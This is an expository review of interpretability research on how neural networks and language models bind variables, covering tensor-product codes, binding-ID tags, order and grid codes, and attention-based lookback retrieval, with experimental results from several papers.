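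The full-stop vectors therefore seem to bind words mainly to positions in the sentence, which are different from roles such as agent. In "Bob was distrusted by Alice", the agent, Alice, comes last. Someone who decoded such a vector would recover the words in order but would still have to work out who distrusts whom.

These experiments also leave open whether the language models use the code themselves, because the researchers trained the decoders separately.

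### Six tasks in GPT-OSS-20b

The next experiment removed the separate decoders. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, six tasks:

- evaluating expressions such as 7 + −6 * 3;
- choosing the valid conclusion of a syllogism;
- predicting the output of a short Python program;
- turning an active sentence into a passive one;
- changing a sentence from past to present tense;
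- turning a statement into a yes/no question.

They fitted the vectors in all 25 layers, at every token whose vector could vary between examples of a task. They then replaced all these vectors at once and let the model write its answer. The analysis took a little over 3,000 hours of computing time on high-end graphics processors.

Under the best role scheme, each vector holds the current token and all earlier ones. Each role combines the earlier word's function with the function of the word at the vector's position. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the verb", and the vector at "poet" contains it in the role "subject noun, as seen from the object noun".

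With these roles, the model's accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points. Its accuracy with its own vectors was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and above 96% on the other tasks. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse on every task, which is evidence that the vectors combine several pairs. Bidirectional roles did nearly as well on the three grammatical tasks, so we can't tell from the fit alone whether the model relies on grammar or word order there.

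The number of roles is unlikely to explain most of the results, even though a scheme with more roles has more numbers to adjust. The best scheme did have more roles than the bidirectional scheme in the Python task (3,771 against 1,329), but it also did better on syllogisms, where it had fewer (1,772 against 1,956). With the letter lists, the neighbour scheme had 729 roles and consistently did worse than the bidirectional scheme, which had 21.

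Each fitted vector is a sum of separate contributions from the tokens, so no part of it depends on two numbers jointly. In "7 + −6 * 3", the fitted vectors can't include a term for the product of −6 and 3, so the model must compute that product while it writes the answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about how the model can represent a problem, but much weaker evidence about which intermediate results it normally computes as it reads.

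### Editing one pair at a time

If a vector is a sum of contributions, one can change a single pair by subtracting its contribution and adding that of another. To turn the code for Q M Z into the code for Q M U, one subtracts "Z third" and adds "U third". Soulos and colleagues introduced this kind of edit and called it "constituent surgery". In their network for commands, they replaced "opposite" with "around" in the code for "jump opposite left". The output changed from two left turns and a jump to alternating left turns and jumps. The network usually gave the expected output even after several such edits in a row.

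McCoy and colleagues made 31 kinds of edit to GPT-OSS-20b, with 100 examples of each. On average, 90.3% of the edits changed the output as predicted. To move "clever" from the object to the subject in "The spy helped the clever poet", for example, they subtract it as an adjective of the object and add it as an adjective of the subject. These are some of the results:

| Edit | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
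| Replace a number | Arithmetic | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers | Arithmetic | 0.978 |
| Replace an element of a list | Python | 0.99 |
| Change which function the program calls | Python | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Python | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | Change of tense | 0.980 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | Change of tense | 0.958 |
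| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | Change of tense | 0.892 |

All but one of these are above the overall mean, so some of the other edits must have worked less well. The edits are still better evidence than the fit. Replacing every vector at once shows only that the fitted vectors contain enough information, whereas a successful edit shows that the model responds to one pair separately from the rest.

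The edits might still have worked by changing a word's position in the sentence rather than its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues checked this with pairs of edits that change word order in the same way but grammar in different ways. One edit moves "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian" in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian". The other does the same in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both sentences, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place, but the librarian is the object of the verb in the first and part of a prepositional phrase in the second. Edits succeeded in 94 to 100% of cases when applied to the sentence type they were computed for. When the researchers applied each edit to the other sentence type, success fell to 7% or less for sentences with prepositional phrases and ranged from 0 to 61% for sentences with relative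 clauses. The model therefore uses grammatical roles, but in some constructions it also seems to rely partly on word order.

### Why small edits can change a word but not the structure

Each edit to GPT-OSS-20b has to change many vectors, because the best role scheme assumes that every later position contains its own record of each earlier word. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", McCoy and colleagues changed the vectors at "spy" and at every token after it, in all layers. They also tried changing only the vectors at the edited word's position. These local edits worked almost as well as the full ones for replacing a word, but much less well for changing the structure.

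This is probably because the model identifies a word mainly from the word's own position but works out the structure from several positions. If a local edit relabels "clever" as an adjective of the subject in "The spy helped the clever poet", the vectors at "poet" and at the full stop still encode it as an adjective of the object, so the model has conflicting information when it writes its answer. After a local edit from "spy" to "astronaut", the later vectors still contain traces of "spy", but the model seems to make little use of them.

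This pattern also fits address-based binding, in which items stay at their own token positions and attention retrieves them. A network could well use both this lookup and a tensor-product code spread over many positions. An auditor who edits a single position may therefore fail to change who did what to whom, even if the model does represent it.

### What a close fit establishes

McCoy and colleagues say they are committed only to the view that a network binds by multiplication and combines the pairs by addition. They don't claim to have shown that networks use tensor products in particular. DISCOVER would also fit a network that used circular convolution or another of the major vector symbolic architectures, which share these operations with tensor products.

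The fit is more direct evidence that the network adds the vectors for its pairs than that it forms each one by multiplication, because the formula also covers summed tags and atomic pair features. We can rule out summed tags wherever one vector holds several pairs and the decoder can still tell their order, as in the bottleneck transformer. Atomic features are harder to rule out, because 26 letters and 21 bidirectional roles make 546 possible pairs, and the 400 columns of the fitted W are nearly enough to give each pair an unrelated code. McCoy and colleagues recognise this problem, and they also tested DISCOVER on pairs withheld from its training.

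A similar difficulty arises in the work of Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026). In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, they studied a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They treated the 64 squares as roles and the three possible states of a square (own piece, opponent's piece or empty) as fillers. A decoder built on tensor products recovered the squares' states with 99% accuracy. When they used the decoder to edit a square's state, the model's predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules require.

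But edits based on ordinary linear probes, with separate directions for each square, worked about as well. The tensor-product decoder also did not compress the squares much. It needed vectors of length 52 for the 64 squares, which gives 52 × 2 = 104 directions, while separate probes need 128, two per square, because only the differences between the three scores matter. The learned vectors for the squares are better evidence for shared structure. They form a curved surface that follows the rows and columns of the board, although nobody had described that layout to the model.

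DISCOVER has other limits, most of which McCoy and colleagues point out. The experimenter has to supply the roles. The method of Soulos and colleagues avoids this, but they designed it for networks that put the whole input into one vector. A richer role scheme can also imitate a simpler one. If a network records only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles will fit it perfectly, because the fit can give "third and last" and "third and second from last" the same vector. A good fit therefore means that the scheme contains everything the network uses, but the scheme may contain more. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, because a scheme that distinguishes "the user's goal" from "the model's goal" could fit well even if the model made no such distinction.

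The tasks were also narrow. The researchers generated the inputs from templates, and a simple program could compute the answers. McCoy and colleagues did not test ordinary conversation, where the fillers and roles are much less clear.

Networks often generalise badly to new combinations, which is another puzzle if they build their codes from reusable parts. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on a word such as "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce well-structured codes only for the combinations that occur in the training data. That would explain why networks with well-structured codes still generalise badly, but it would also mean that a code which looks systematic in an audit could fail on unfamiliar inputs.

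### When the fitted vectors work better than the real ones

In one experiment, researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences from the full-stop vectors of GPT-OSS-20b's middle layer. They trained it only on real vectors, yet it reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the real vectors and 96% from their fitted replacements.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors follow a tensor-product code with some noise, that the decoder learns to rely on the code, and that the fitted vectors contain the code without the noise. In the dispute over connectionism, this puts them between Fodor and Pylyshyn, who held that such a network would merely implement a symbolic system, and those who hoped to do without symbols altogether. Smolensky proposed this middle position, limitivism, in 1988. It holds that networks approach symbolic systems in some limit, such as unlimited training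 or zero noise, but only approximate them in practice.

The result suggests that the sum of pairs is the part of the vector that the decoder uses, but the rest may not be noise. The fit averages over many sentences, so it removes anything that the sum can't express, including information about how particular words interact. That information would interfere with a decoder that only has to repeat the sentence, but the language model might use it for something else. McCoy and colleagues suggest that deviations from the sum may help networks with the parts of language that don't follow strict rules. About one in ten edits failed, perhaps because the model treats its symbols only approximately, or perhaps because the fitted contributions are slightly wrong.

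### How a transformer could process such a code

DISCOVER describes the vectors but not how the network computes them. McCoy and colleagues note that the operations available to most networks don't include the tensor product, and they leave open how trained networks produce vectors with this structure.

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, built a transformer that processes symbols by design. Its task is to infer a pattern from one example and apply it to new material. The example might pair "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the network should write "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". It also has to work with strings of random symbols, so it can't rely on knowledge of English.

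They wrote the procedure as a list of rules. Each rule checks whether certain variables have certain values and, if so, assigns new values to variables. A compiler translates the rules into attention queries, keys and values, and then into the weights of a transformer. They also proved that their programming language is Turing-universal, meaning it can express any computation that a computer can perform.

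Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) explain in the online appendices to the journal version how this transformer stores its variables. The residual stream at each position has a separate subspace for each variable, such as the symbol, its position and the part of the pattern it belongs to. This role-filler code is the simplest kind of tensor-product code, as in NETtalk. Attention then compares these variables across positions to look up the symbol that should come next.

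The construction shows that a transformer can process symbols exactly, which critics of neural networks had long doubted, but it doesn't show that training leads to such a mechanism. The machine consists only of attention layers, its attention is discrete instead of a weighted average, and the programming language allows layers to repeat, which standard transformers don't do. Smolensky and colleagues say they can't yet explain how trained language models perform the task, and they offer their design as a source of hypotheses for others to test on those models.

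## The view that networks add a tag to each item

A network that keeps a separate vector for each item, as a transformer does for each token, can bind two items by adding matching tags to their vectors. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that language models do this, and called the tags binding IDs.

Their main example is a short text which states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A model that has to name the city where Bob lives should answer Bangkok. The people are the entities in this text and the countries are their attributes. According to the proposal,

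vector at entity k = content of the entity + entity tag k,

vector at attribute k = content of the attribute + attribute tag k.

Alice and France carry the tags for pair 1, and Bob and Thailand carry the tags for pair 2. The two tags of a pair can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them. To answer the question about Bob, the model finds the attribute whose tag matches Bob's, which is Thailand, and retrieves Thailand's capital.

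### Swapping the tags of two countries

Nobody can read a tag directly, because each vector also contains an item's content. The difference between two tags is easier to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt ran LLaMA-30b on 500 texts with varying names and countries, subtracted the vector at the first country from the vector at the second, and averaged the results. The countries vary at random, so their contents cancel out on average and leave

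Δ = attribute tag 2 − attribute tag 1.

They then added Δ to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand", in every layer. If the proposal is right, France now carries tag 2 and Thailand carries tag 1, although the text is unchanged. The model should answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and it did. Swapping the tags of the two people had the same effect. These are the shares of answers that still agreed with the text:

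| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors on the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors on the people | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The random vectors had the same length as the real ones. The double swap is the more convincing control because the two edits together restored the right answers. If the edits merely damaged the model's record of who lives where, two would have done more damage than one.

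The model can also reason from the edited record. In a harder task, LLaMA-65b was told that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France. It had to infer that she lives in Paris, and then find the favourite colour of "the person living in Paris". Either swap alone reduced accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%, and both together brought it back to at least 71%.

### Factorizability and position independence

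The proposal makes two further predictions. The first, factorizability, is that the vector at an attribute contains all the information the model uses about that attribute, including its tag. Suppose a second text begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Italy". The vector at "Italy" should then contain Italy plus tag 1. Copying it over the vector at "France" in the first text should make the model place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern. When they copied the vectors for both the first person and the first country, the model gave the right city for the new person. When they asked about the old person, it spread its probability about evenly over the candidates.

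These tests held the vectors at all later tokens fixed, so the results are about how the model uses its stored vectors, not how it produces them.

The second prediction is position independence, meaning that the model's answers should not depend on where the people and countries appear in the text, as they would if the model had no tags and simply paired each person with the next country. LLaMA and Pythia, the two model families in the study, apply position information inside attention at each layer instead of storing it in the residual stream, so a researcher can change where a vector appears to be without changing the vector. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of the two people in small steps, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries slightly raised the probability of whichever country came later, no matter which person the question was about.

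### How far the tags carry over

Tags from one task often work in another. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between tags, which reduced accuracy to chance (33%). They then added differences estimated from the same task or from other tasks. Tags from the same task raised accuracy to 88%. Tags from sentences that list the people first and the countries afterwards raised it to 87%, those from sentences about favourite foods to 80%, those from coloured shapes to 71%, and those from short biographies to only 47%. New tags made by mixing old ones also worked, provided the tags of different pairs were far enough apart.

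The swaps worked better in larger models. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) also got the swaps to work in small networks trained from scratch, when the training data were varied enough.

Feng and Steinhardt extended the test to sentences with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." The swaps worked almost perfectly, but in each test one of the three terms was the same in both sentences. The model only had to match the other two, so this is weak evidence about binding three things at once.

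Feng and Steinhardt also found that one model, Tulu-13b, did not rely on tags when a multiple-choice question listed the options first, such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". Copying the vectors at the last token of "Negative" and the space after it from one text into the other was enough to change which letter went with which option. Those tokens were identical in the two texts, so their vectors must have contained the letter as well as the option. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. It is closer to the codes in the previous two sections, which put both members of a pair into one vector.

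### Tags as order of mention

In all the texts about Alice and Bob, the first person goes with the first country, so the items in pair 2 are always the second person and the second country mentioned. Δ is therefore also an average difference between second and first mentions. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) proposes that the tag records order.

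Dai and colleagues used texts that list seven objects in seven boxes. One text puts coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H and so on, and the model has to complete "Box Z contains the". They took the vectors at the box name in this final phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the boxes were arranged along one direction in the order the text mentioned them.

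They then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee". Further steps gave "map" twice, then "string", "watch" and "meat". The model repeated "map" and skipped the coat because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or jump over the next. Across many texts, three steps most often produced the object three places further on.

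Dai and colleagues found that the values along the direction follow the order in which the boxes are mentioned, not their token positions. When they put filler phrases of different lengths in front of the text, the values kept this order and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. The ordering also remained when they repeated a fixed sentence so that the second box in one text and the third box in another had the same token position. This agrees with the position test of Feng and Steinhardt, because if a vector already encodes "second", changing its apparent position doesn't remove that information.

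A harder problem for the tag view came from texts that mention objects and boxes without connecting them, such as "I see an apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The order codes of the apple and the box matched nearly as well as when the apple was in the box. Matching tags therefore don't show that a model represents two things as related. An auditor who found that "deceive" and "the user" shared the code for "second" could not conclude that the model had linked them. But Dai and colleagues examined only the vectors in the question, so the vectors in the text itself may record the relation in some other way.

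### A grid of entities and relations

A single number is not enough when each entity has several attributes. If Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, the model has to record how each city relates to him, as well as that both belong to him. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied stories with three entities and four relations, such as three people who each have a city they were born in, live in, love and dislike. They gave each city two numbers. The entity index shows whether the city belongs to the first, second or third person, and the relation index shows which of the four relations it fills. If Jose comes second in the story, Berlin has the indices (2, 2).

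They generated a thousand stories in each of five domains and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as natural prose. For every attribute, they took the vector at layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct's 32 layers. They then used partial least squares, a form of regression that finds a few directions along which the vectors vary together with the labels, and predicts the labels from the vectors' positions along those directions. With two to five directions, they could predict the two indices almost perfectly. The signal was strongest between layers 10 and 20, and Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

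On a plot of the first two directions, the attributes form a rough grid, with the entity index increasing one way and the relation index another. A sum of tags would produce such a grid:

vector at "Berlin" = content of Berlin + tag for entity 2 + tag for relation 2.

This would solve Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem of two beliefs in one code, because the entity tag keeps the facts about each person together.

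To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions by analogy, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The answer is Berlin, because Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin. The model could have answered a direct question such as "Jose is now living in" by matching similar words in the story. For each attribute in 50 stories, they moved its vector towards each of 10,000 points spread over the plane of the grid and recorded the model's score for that attribute as the answer. The plane divided into cells, one for each pair of indices. Within a cell, the attribute with those indices scored highest, and its score declined smoothly with distance from the centre. Some cells were missing in some domains, probably because two dimensions are too few to separate them all.

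As a control, they pushed the vectors with increasing force along the grid directions and along randomly chosen ones. Accuracy fell sharply with the grid directions and hardly at all with the random ones. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have lowered accuracy, but the test is lenient because the vectors have 4,096 entries and most random directions have little to do with any particular task.

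In steering experiments, Dai and colleagues raised the relation index of the example in the question by one. The score of the original answer fell, and the score of the answer predicted by the new index rose. In one case the answer changed from China to France. Changing the entity index of the name in the question, or either index at the final token, also shifted the scores as predicted. They infer that the model takes the relation from the example and the entity from the name, combines the two indices at the final token, and looks for the attribute in the story that has both.

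### Is the grid merely positional?

The relation index could just record whether a city came first, second, third or fourth in the passage about its person. To test this, Dai and colleagues shuffled the cities of the second and third person but kept each city's original index, and the grid remained. Decoders fitted to either the shuffled or the original stories predicted the indices in the other set with an R² of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect prediction). The grid also remained when other entities came between two mentions of the same one. In 13 further story patterns, in which different entities had different sets of relations, R² stayed around 0.95.

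Another test used relations with similar meanings. In one story, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. The two jobs Bob does had similar positions in the grid's subspace, as did the two he dislikes. A code for order alone would not produce this, and Dai and colleagues conclude that the subspace also carries meaning.

That conclusion seems right, but it raises doubts about the word "index". In the example stories, each domain introduces its relations in the same order, so "lives in" is always the second relation. The apparent relation index may largely represent the relation's meaning rather than its position. Stories that introduced the relations in different orders would help separate the two.

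The evidence that different domains share one grid is also weaker than it looks. A decoder fitted to one domain often did badly in another. Dai and colleagues improved its performance by adding a correction vector for each cell, equal to the average difference between the two domains for that cell. But choosing the correction requires knowing the cell, and each correction necessarily moves its cell's average vector to the right place. They acknowledge that the correction vectors may contain information about the indices.

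The decoder had mixed results on real text. In Re-DocRED, a standard collection of documents with labelled relations, it worked better on documents that resembled its training documents. This limits how useful the grid is for monitoring a model's bindings, a use Dai and colleagues also propose.

### Order codes in images

Vision-language models also have to bind. Their vision encoder turns an image into a grid of tokens, which their language model reads along with the text. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed five models images of three coloured squares in a row or column and asked, for example, what colour the square to the left of the green one was.

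The first experiment replaced the vector at the last token of the question with the vector from a run with a different image and question. In Qwen2-VL-7B, doing this at layers 0 to 19 had no effect. At layers 20 to 22, the model looked up the other run's position in its own image. For example, if the correct answer in the other run was the colour of the third square, the model named the colour of the third square in its own image. From layer 23 on, it gave the colour from the other image. The model therefore works out the position before it retrieves the colour.

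The place information comes mainly from the vision encoder, and background tokens carry it too. Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the objects' tokens to predict whether an object was first, second or third. The same probes, when applied to the background, divided the image into strips of "first", "second" and "third". Swapping the left and right strips, including the background, made the model name the square on the wrong side, but swapping only the squares' tokens did not do this reliably. A researcher who edited only an object's tokens might therefore conclude that the model doesn't store the object's place.

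The language model can partly make up for missing place information. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a lone square of the same colour from the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, where chance is 33%. In this condition, swapping only the squares' tokens did change the answers, but only in the middle layers (11 to 20), so the language model had built its own order code. Pixtral-12B appears to depend on this kind of code even with intact images, which may be why it answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

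On photographs, they added the probes' directions to all the image tokens to strengthen the order code. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4b's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions, but they chose the best strength for each image. With a single strength chosen in advance on other images, the method corrected 32 to 38% of Qwen's errors and 22 to 29% of Gemma's, while random directions corrected between 0 and 19%. It isn't clear why the method helps, because their formula adds the same vector to every token, which can't by itself mark one object as further left than another.

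### What happens when items share a vector

The obvious objection is that summing the tagged vectors loses the pairing, as the hand calculations showed. Swapping the tags on France and Thailand would not change the total for Alice, France, Bob and Thailand.

Separate token positions avoid this because the model never has to use that total. When the question is about Bob, attention at the last token can search for the attribute tag that matches Bob's. The key at "Thailand" contains that tag and the key at "France" does not, so attention puts nearly all its weight on "Thailand" and copies mainly that country's content to the last token. No tag is required there to tell the countries apart. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports a subspace for order of mention in attention's queries and keys, which is where that information would have to be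 for this search to work.

The scheme should therefore struggle when a text forces two bindings onto one token. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Slot Machines* with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here "food" must be bound to both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance when asked who does what with which item, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, often failed. A model can score 75% by recording one binding per object and guessing the other, so a score up to that level doesn't show success. When each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), most models were nearly perfect.

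Despite these failures, a token can hold information about more than one entity. In lists of characters, Bogdan and Lindsey could read the traits of both the current and the previous character from the same vector in Qwen3-32B. The direction for "the current character is brave" was almost unrelated to the direction for "the previous character was brave". A plain added tag would not produce this difference, because "brave" would keep the same direction in both cases and only the tag would differ.

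The model used the information about the previous character only for some questions. Editing it changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect on the model's answers about whether someone in the list was tall, or who that was. For those questions, the model used the tokens where the text described the character, as the tag view predicts.

The two strongest models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly answered the "prepares and consumes" questions correctly. Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine these models' activations. The models may have a code that keeps two pairs separate in one vector, or they may work out the answer from several tokens, for example by first finding "Alice prepares" and then looking for the object that follows.

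## The view that attention binds by looking up addresses

Several research groups think that transformers often bind variables to values much as a conventional computer does, by looking up each value at an address. On this view, each item stays at its own token position, the vector there also contains something that works as an address, and attention uses that address to fetch the item for a later token.

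The address view is compatible with the tag view, because a tag can serve as an address. But the address view is mainly about how a model retrieves an item, and it allows other kinds of addresses, such as a variable's name.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of retrieval a lookback. Attention first copies a piece of identifying information, such as "second drink mentioned", to two places. One copy, the address, sits at a token that also holds the payload, which is the content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, such as the last token of a question. The pointer produces a query that matches the key produced by the address, and attention then copies the payload to the pointer's token.

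Lookbacks resemble induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. In an induction head, information about the earlier token passes only to the token that follows it, whereas a lookback copies the same information to both the place that stores the content and the place that needs it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this because they process a text before the question appears, and labelling items for later use is easier than preparing for every possible question.

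The main evidence in *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, comes from transplanting a pointer between two stories. In the first story of their example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. In the second, Carla fills a cup with tea and then Bob fills a bottle with water. Both stories end with a question about what Carla believes the cup contains. She filled it herself, so the answers are coffee and tea.

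The researchers copied the vector at the final colon, just before the answer, from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector contained the answer itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. A pointer explains this result. The answer in the tea story is the first drink, so the copied vector points to the first drink, which in the coffee story is beer. The effect was consistent across 80 examples.

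The model needs another lookback to identify the right drink. According to Prakash and colleagues, the vector at each drink contains order-of-mention codes for the character, the container and the drink. The model takes the codes for Carla and the cup from the question, attends to the drink whose vector contains both, and retrieves that drink's own code. It then uses this code to fetch the word "coffee". When the researchers swapped the codes between the two drinks in layers 33 to 38, the answer changed as predicted.

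The model therefore does store some combined codes. The vector at "coffee" also contains information about Carla and the cup. But each combined code covers only one fact, and the two facts in the story stay at separate positions.

### How a transformer learned to follow chains of variables

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied how a network acquires this ability. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on programs of 17 lines. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable equal to a digit or to another variable, and the last line names the variable whose value the model has to give. A program might contain

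b = 8, q = b, z = q

and ask for z. The answer is three steps away, and the other lines contain chains that lead elsewhere. The chains that matter have between one and four steps.

For the first 800 training steps, the model learned little more than that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. After step 14,000, accuracy rose again and eventually exceeded 99.9% on programs that were not in the training data.

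To see how the trained model finds the answer, Wu and colleagues ran each program a second time with a different number at the start of the chain, and copied vectors from that run into the first. In the example, copying changed the answer first at the position of "8", then in later layers at "b" in the line "q = b", then at "q" in the line "z = q", and finally at the query. Attention heads therefore pass the number down the chain one assignment at a time. One head in layer 8 handles both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model stores values in a similar form at each step.

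For attention to look up a value by address, the vector at the right-hand side of a line must record both the value and the variable it belongs to. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as expected in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. They describe the residual stream as an addressable memory, with the variable's name as the address.

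Tokens in this model can't attend to later ones, so the vector at "q" in "z = q" can't depend on the question in the last line. The model must therefore pass values down at least some chains before it reaches that question, which determines which of them it will need.

The account has gaps. In four-step programs, the experiments could not trace the number past the second assignment. The model also kept its early shortcut, in which the number often goes straight to the final colon in the first layer if the answer is on the first line. The general mechanism overrides this shortcut only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The same model can therefore reach correct answers through different mechanisms, only one of which involves looking up a variable.

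### Variables without names

A program names its variables, but in many reasoning tasks the model has to work out what the variables are. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models random tokens that follow a pattern, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and then an incomplete line, "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the pattern had been ABB, the answer would have been "ixe". Llama-3.1 70B gets 95% of these problems right. Yang and colleagues attribute this to three kinds of attention head:

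- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens within an example. When the third token matches the first, they write "A" at the third position, whatever the token is. They can do this because the values they copy contain a token's place in the example instead of its identity.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, look at the ends of the earlier examples and predict that the next variable is A.
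- Retrieval heads, in late layers, look for the token that plays the part of A in the incomplete line and copy it, which gives "ks".

To separate variables from tokens, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which an example ends with the same token, but that token repeats the example's first token in one prompt and its second token in the other. Moving the outputs of the first two kinds of head between these prompts shifted the model towards the answer for the other pattern. In an earlier version of the work, disabling the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas disabling less important heads in the same layers did so only when almost none were left. The symbolic induction heads overlap little with ordinary induction heads (a correlation of 0.13).

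The variables are not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain traces of the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues tested 13 models on this task and on two kinds of analogy. They found good evidence for the three kinds of head in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, but no clear evidence in GPT-2.

Their account doesn't explain how the model first binds "ks" to A. They assume that it adds a tag for A to the vector at "ks", as Feng and Steinhardt proposed, and point out that this requires a separate slot for each token.

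Li and Webb found that much smaller transformers can solve a similar task without the last two kinds of head. These models copy both tokens of the incomplete line into the vector at the final position, each into its own subspace. They then rotate one or the other, depending on the pattern, into the part of the vector that determines the output. This is a role-filler code in a single vector, so a model's success on the task doesn't show that it retrieves the answer by address.

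Li and Webb also trained a network without attention. It learned to match entities with attributes, and exchanging its tags changed the answer every time. Binding therefore does not require attention. But this network receives its input as one long vector with 64 entries reserved for each token, and the entities and attributes always appear in the same places. Fixed connections can replace a lookup when the positions never change. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how the network does the binding.

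### Three ways of finding the right item

If models retrieve items by address, the experiments on tags suggested that the address is the order of mention, but most of those experiments used only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used up to 20 groups of items and found that models combine three kinds of address.

Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. Positional retrieval finds the fourth pair and returns what its person loves. Lexical retrieval looks for the item whose vector contains "Tim". Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer that comes from "tea" itself and leads back to it.

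Reflexive retrieval is useful when a question asks for the earlier word in a pair, such as who loves tea, given "Tim loves tea". The vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", because attention can't read later words, so the model can't find Tim by looking for "tea" in his vector. Instead, the vector at "tea" holds a pointer to Tim. When "tea" appears again in the question, it copies this pointer from the earlier "tea" and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find Tim.

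All three kinds of retrieval normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers wrote a second text in which they come apart: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by the question of what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the last token of this question into the run on the original text. The answer then depends on what the vector contains:

| Content of the copied vector | Pair it leads to in the original text | Answer |
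|---|---|---|
| "Second pair" (positional) | Joe and jam | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | Ann and ale | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | Pete and pie | pie |

If the copied vector had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

One of these results is ambiguous, since the vector might already contain the answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed Ann's food in the second text to cod, which the original text doesn't mention. Copying the vector at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model say "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier vector must therefore have contained a pointer rather than the answer itself, and the original text had nothing for it to point to.

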